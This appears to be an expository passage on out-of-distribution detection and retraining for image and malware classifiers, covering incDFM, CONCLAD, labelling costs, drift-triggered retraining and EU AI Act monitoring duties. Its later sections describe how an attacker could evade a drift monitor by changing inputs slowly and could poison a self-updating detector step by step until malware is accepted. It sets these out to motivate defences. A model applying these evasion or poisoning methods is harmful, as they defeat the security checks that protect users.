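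An earlier method handles familiar classes whose appearance keeps changing. In *Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection* (2023), Wu, Lu and colleagues trained a network on simulated sequences of changes so that a small part of it could later adjust using 100 unlabelled images per stage. The method also generates artificial unknown examples near the edge of each class. On CIFAR-10 images with changing corruptions, its average AUROC was 70.6%, compared with 66.4% for the next best method, but its FPR@95 was 85.9%. The method assumes that every image it adapts to belongs to a known class, so a separate step must first remove unknown images.

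### Learning new classes from flagged inputs

Some systems also train the classifier to recognize the new classes that the detector finds. The detector's mistakes then enter the training data of both the classifier and the detector.

The incDFM method, which Rios, Ahuja and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses no human labels. For each known class it learns the main ways in which the features vary, then measures how badly those patterns reconstruct the features of a new image. It provisionally treats the worst-reconstructed images as a new class, models that class and scores every remaining image again:

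score = error under the closest old class / error under the new class

An image with errors of 6 and 2 scores 3, while one with errors of 6 and 6 scores 1. The method adds the highest-scoring images to the new class and repeats, so it accepts doubtful images only after it has a better model of the class.

The researchers measured the effect of mistaken flags by comparing detectors that learned from their own flags with detectors that learned from the images that were actually new. The figures are average AUROC on CIFAR-10.

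| Detector | Learned from its own flags | Learned from the true new images |
|---|---|---|
| incDFM | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Same score, with one threshold and no repetition | 74.0% | 83.0% |
| Generalised ODIN | 81.6% | 87.3% |
| Confidence | 66.6% | 73.8% |

Mistakes lowered the three simpler detectors' scores by 6 to 9 points but did not lower incDFM's. However, the conditions were easy for incDFM, because each batch contained only one new class, which made up half the images. When several new classes arrive together, incDFM merges them into one and its detection gets worse.

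#### The price of human labels

*CONCLAD* (Rios, Ndiour and colleagues, 2024) extends incDFM to several new classes by having a person label a few images, between 0.6% and 1.25% of each batch in most tests. The person labels mainly ambiguous images, and the system automatically labels those it can classify with confidence. Average AUROC over four datasets was 87.4%. It fell by 3.9 points when the person labelled randomly chosen images and by 16.8 points when the system used no automatic labels. *CUAL* (2024), which studies classification accuracy under similar limits, found that even eight times as many human labels did not make up for leaving out the automatic ones.

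Kaymak and colleagues' system requests a label for every image it flags and treats a new class as learned after 30 labelled examples. On Tiny-ImageNet, 100 new classes would need 3,000 labels, or 30% of the 10,000 images in the stream, not counting requests for familiar images. Requiring 50 examples instead of 30 would add only 0.36 points of accuracy, and stopping at 30 avoided about 26% of the label requests. The experiment took its labels from the dataset, so it did not account for human error or fatigue.

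When a person labels the flagged images, missing an unknown image does more harm than flagging a familiar one. If the system flags a familiar image, the person assigns it to one of the original classes, and the only harm is an unnecessary question. If the detector accepts an unknown image, the person never sees it. The detector is most likely to miss unknown images that closely resemble a known class, so the new class's average is based disproportionately on images that look least like the known classes. Having a person label a small random sample of accepted images would reveal some of these misses. If 1% of accepted images are unknown, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 10.

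### Malware detection

Malware is a harder case because the people who produce the unknown inputs want the classifier to accept them. *Trident* (2026) describes how attackers change their programs after defenders update their tools, and cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions to public detection services. A classifier trained once therefore gets worse as new malware stops resembling its training data.

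Security teams use unfamiliarity scores to reject suspicious files and hold them for inspection, and to choose files for experts to label before the next round of training. *DRMD* (2025) notes that the same methods can serve both purposes, and that studies of Android malware commonly repeat them every month. Experts have to inspect the held files and label the training files, and their time is scarce. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 harmless files a month, experts have to inspect those 1,000 files in addition to any real malware. An attacker could add to this work by submitting many strange but harmless files.

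Teams can also save work by retraining only when a monitor detects a change. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) compared three retraining schedules. Classifiers that were never retrained did relatively poorly, although the amount of change differed greatly between malware families. Frequent retraining greatly improved accuracy but required much more computation. For the third schedule, the researchers clustered recent samples and retrained when a measure of cluster separation crossed a threshold. They judged this a practical and efficient way to improve accuracy. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) tests the same idea with a second monitor, which learns a boundary around known samples.

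These schedules work best when each change is large enough to detect as it happens. An attacker who knows that a monitor compares each week with the last could avoid detection by changing the inputs slowly. If the average score falls by 0.02 standard deviations a week, weekly comparisons may never raise an alarm, but after a year the average will be about one standard deviation lower. Comparing against a fixed reference set would reveal the total change, unless engineers replace the set with recent traffic at each update.

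### Poisoned updates

Any system that learns from the inputs it receives gives outsiders some influence over its next version. An attacker can poison the update by sending inputs chosen for their effect on training.

Suppose a detector accepts files within a distance of 3 from the average of known harmless files, and it updates that average with every file it accepts. The average initially comes from 100 files, and an attacker wants to send malware that lies at a distance of 5. The detector would reject the malware at first, but the attacker can send other files at a distance of just under 3 in the direction of the malware. The first moves the average by about 3/101, or 0.03, so the next one can go slightly further. After about 100 such files, none of which the detector flags, the average has moved by 2 and the detector accepts the malware.

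The incDFM comparison is indirect evidence of this danger. Accidental mistakes in the update data lowered ordinary detectors' AUROC by up to 9 points, and an attacker can choose the most damaging mistakes. incDFM's resistance to accidental errors does not show that it would resist deliberate ones, because an attacker could design inputs that look like confident cases.

Keeping some parts of the system fixed limits the damage. Kaymak and colleagues never change the averages of the original classes after release, so no stream of inputs can move them. Newer classes are more exposed because their averages do change. A wrong label on the thirtieth example of a class moves the average one-thirtieth of the way toward that example, and repeated wrong labels add up. Engineers can also limit how many training examples come from one user. The release test also helps against gradual attacks if outsiders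 cannot influence its images and it includes a comparison with the original version.

### Monitoring duties in the European Union

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release by collecting and analysing data on their performance throughout their lifetime, in proportion to their risks. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy and robustness. The provider must include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation.

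Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it too, following the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A drift alarm could lead a provider to discover a serious incident, but the alarm is not in itself a serious incident.

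The Act does not require drift tests or OOD scores. A provider that logs such scores would need to record the model version with each one. Otherwise, investigators could not later tell a change in the inputs from a change in the model.
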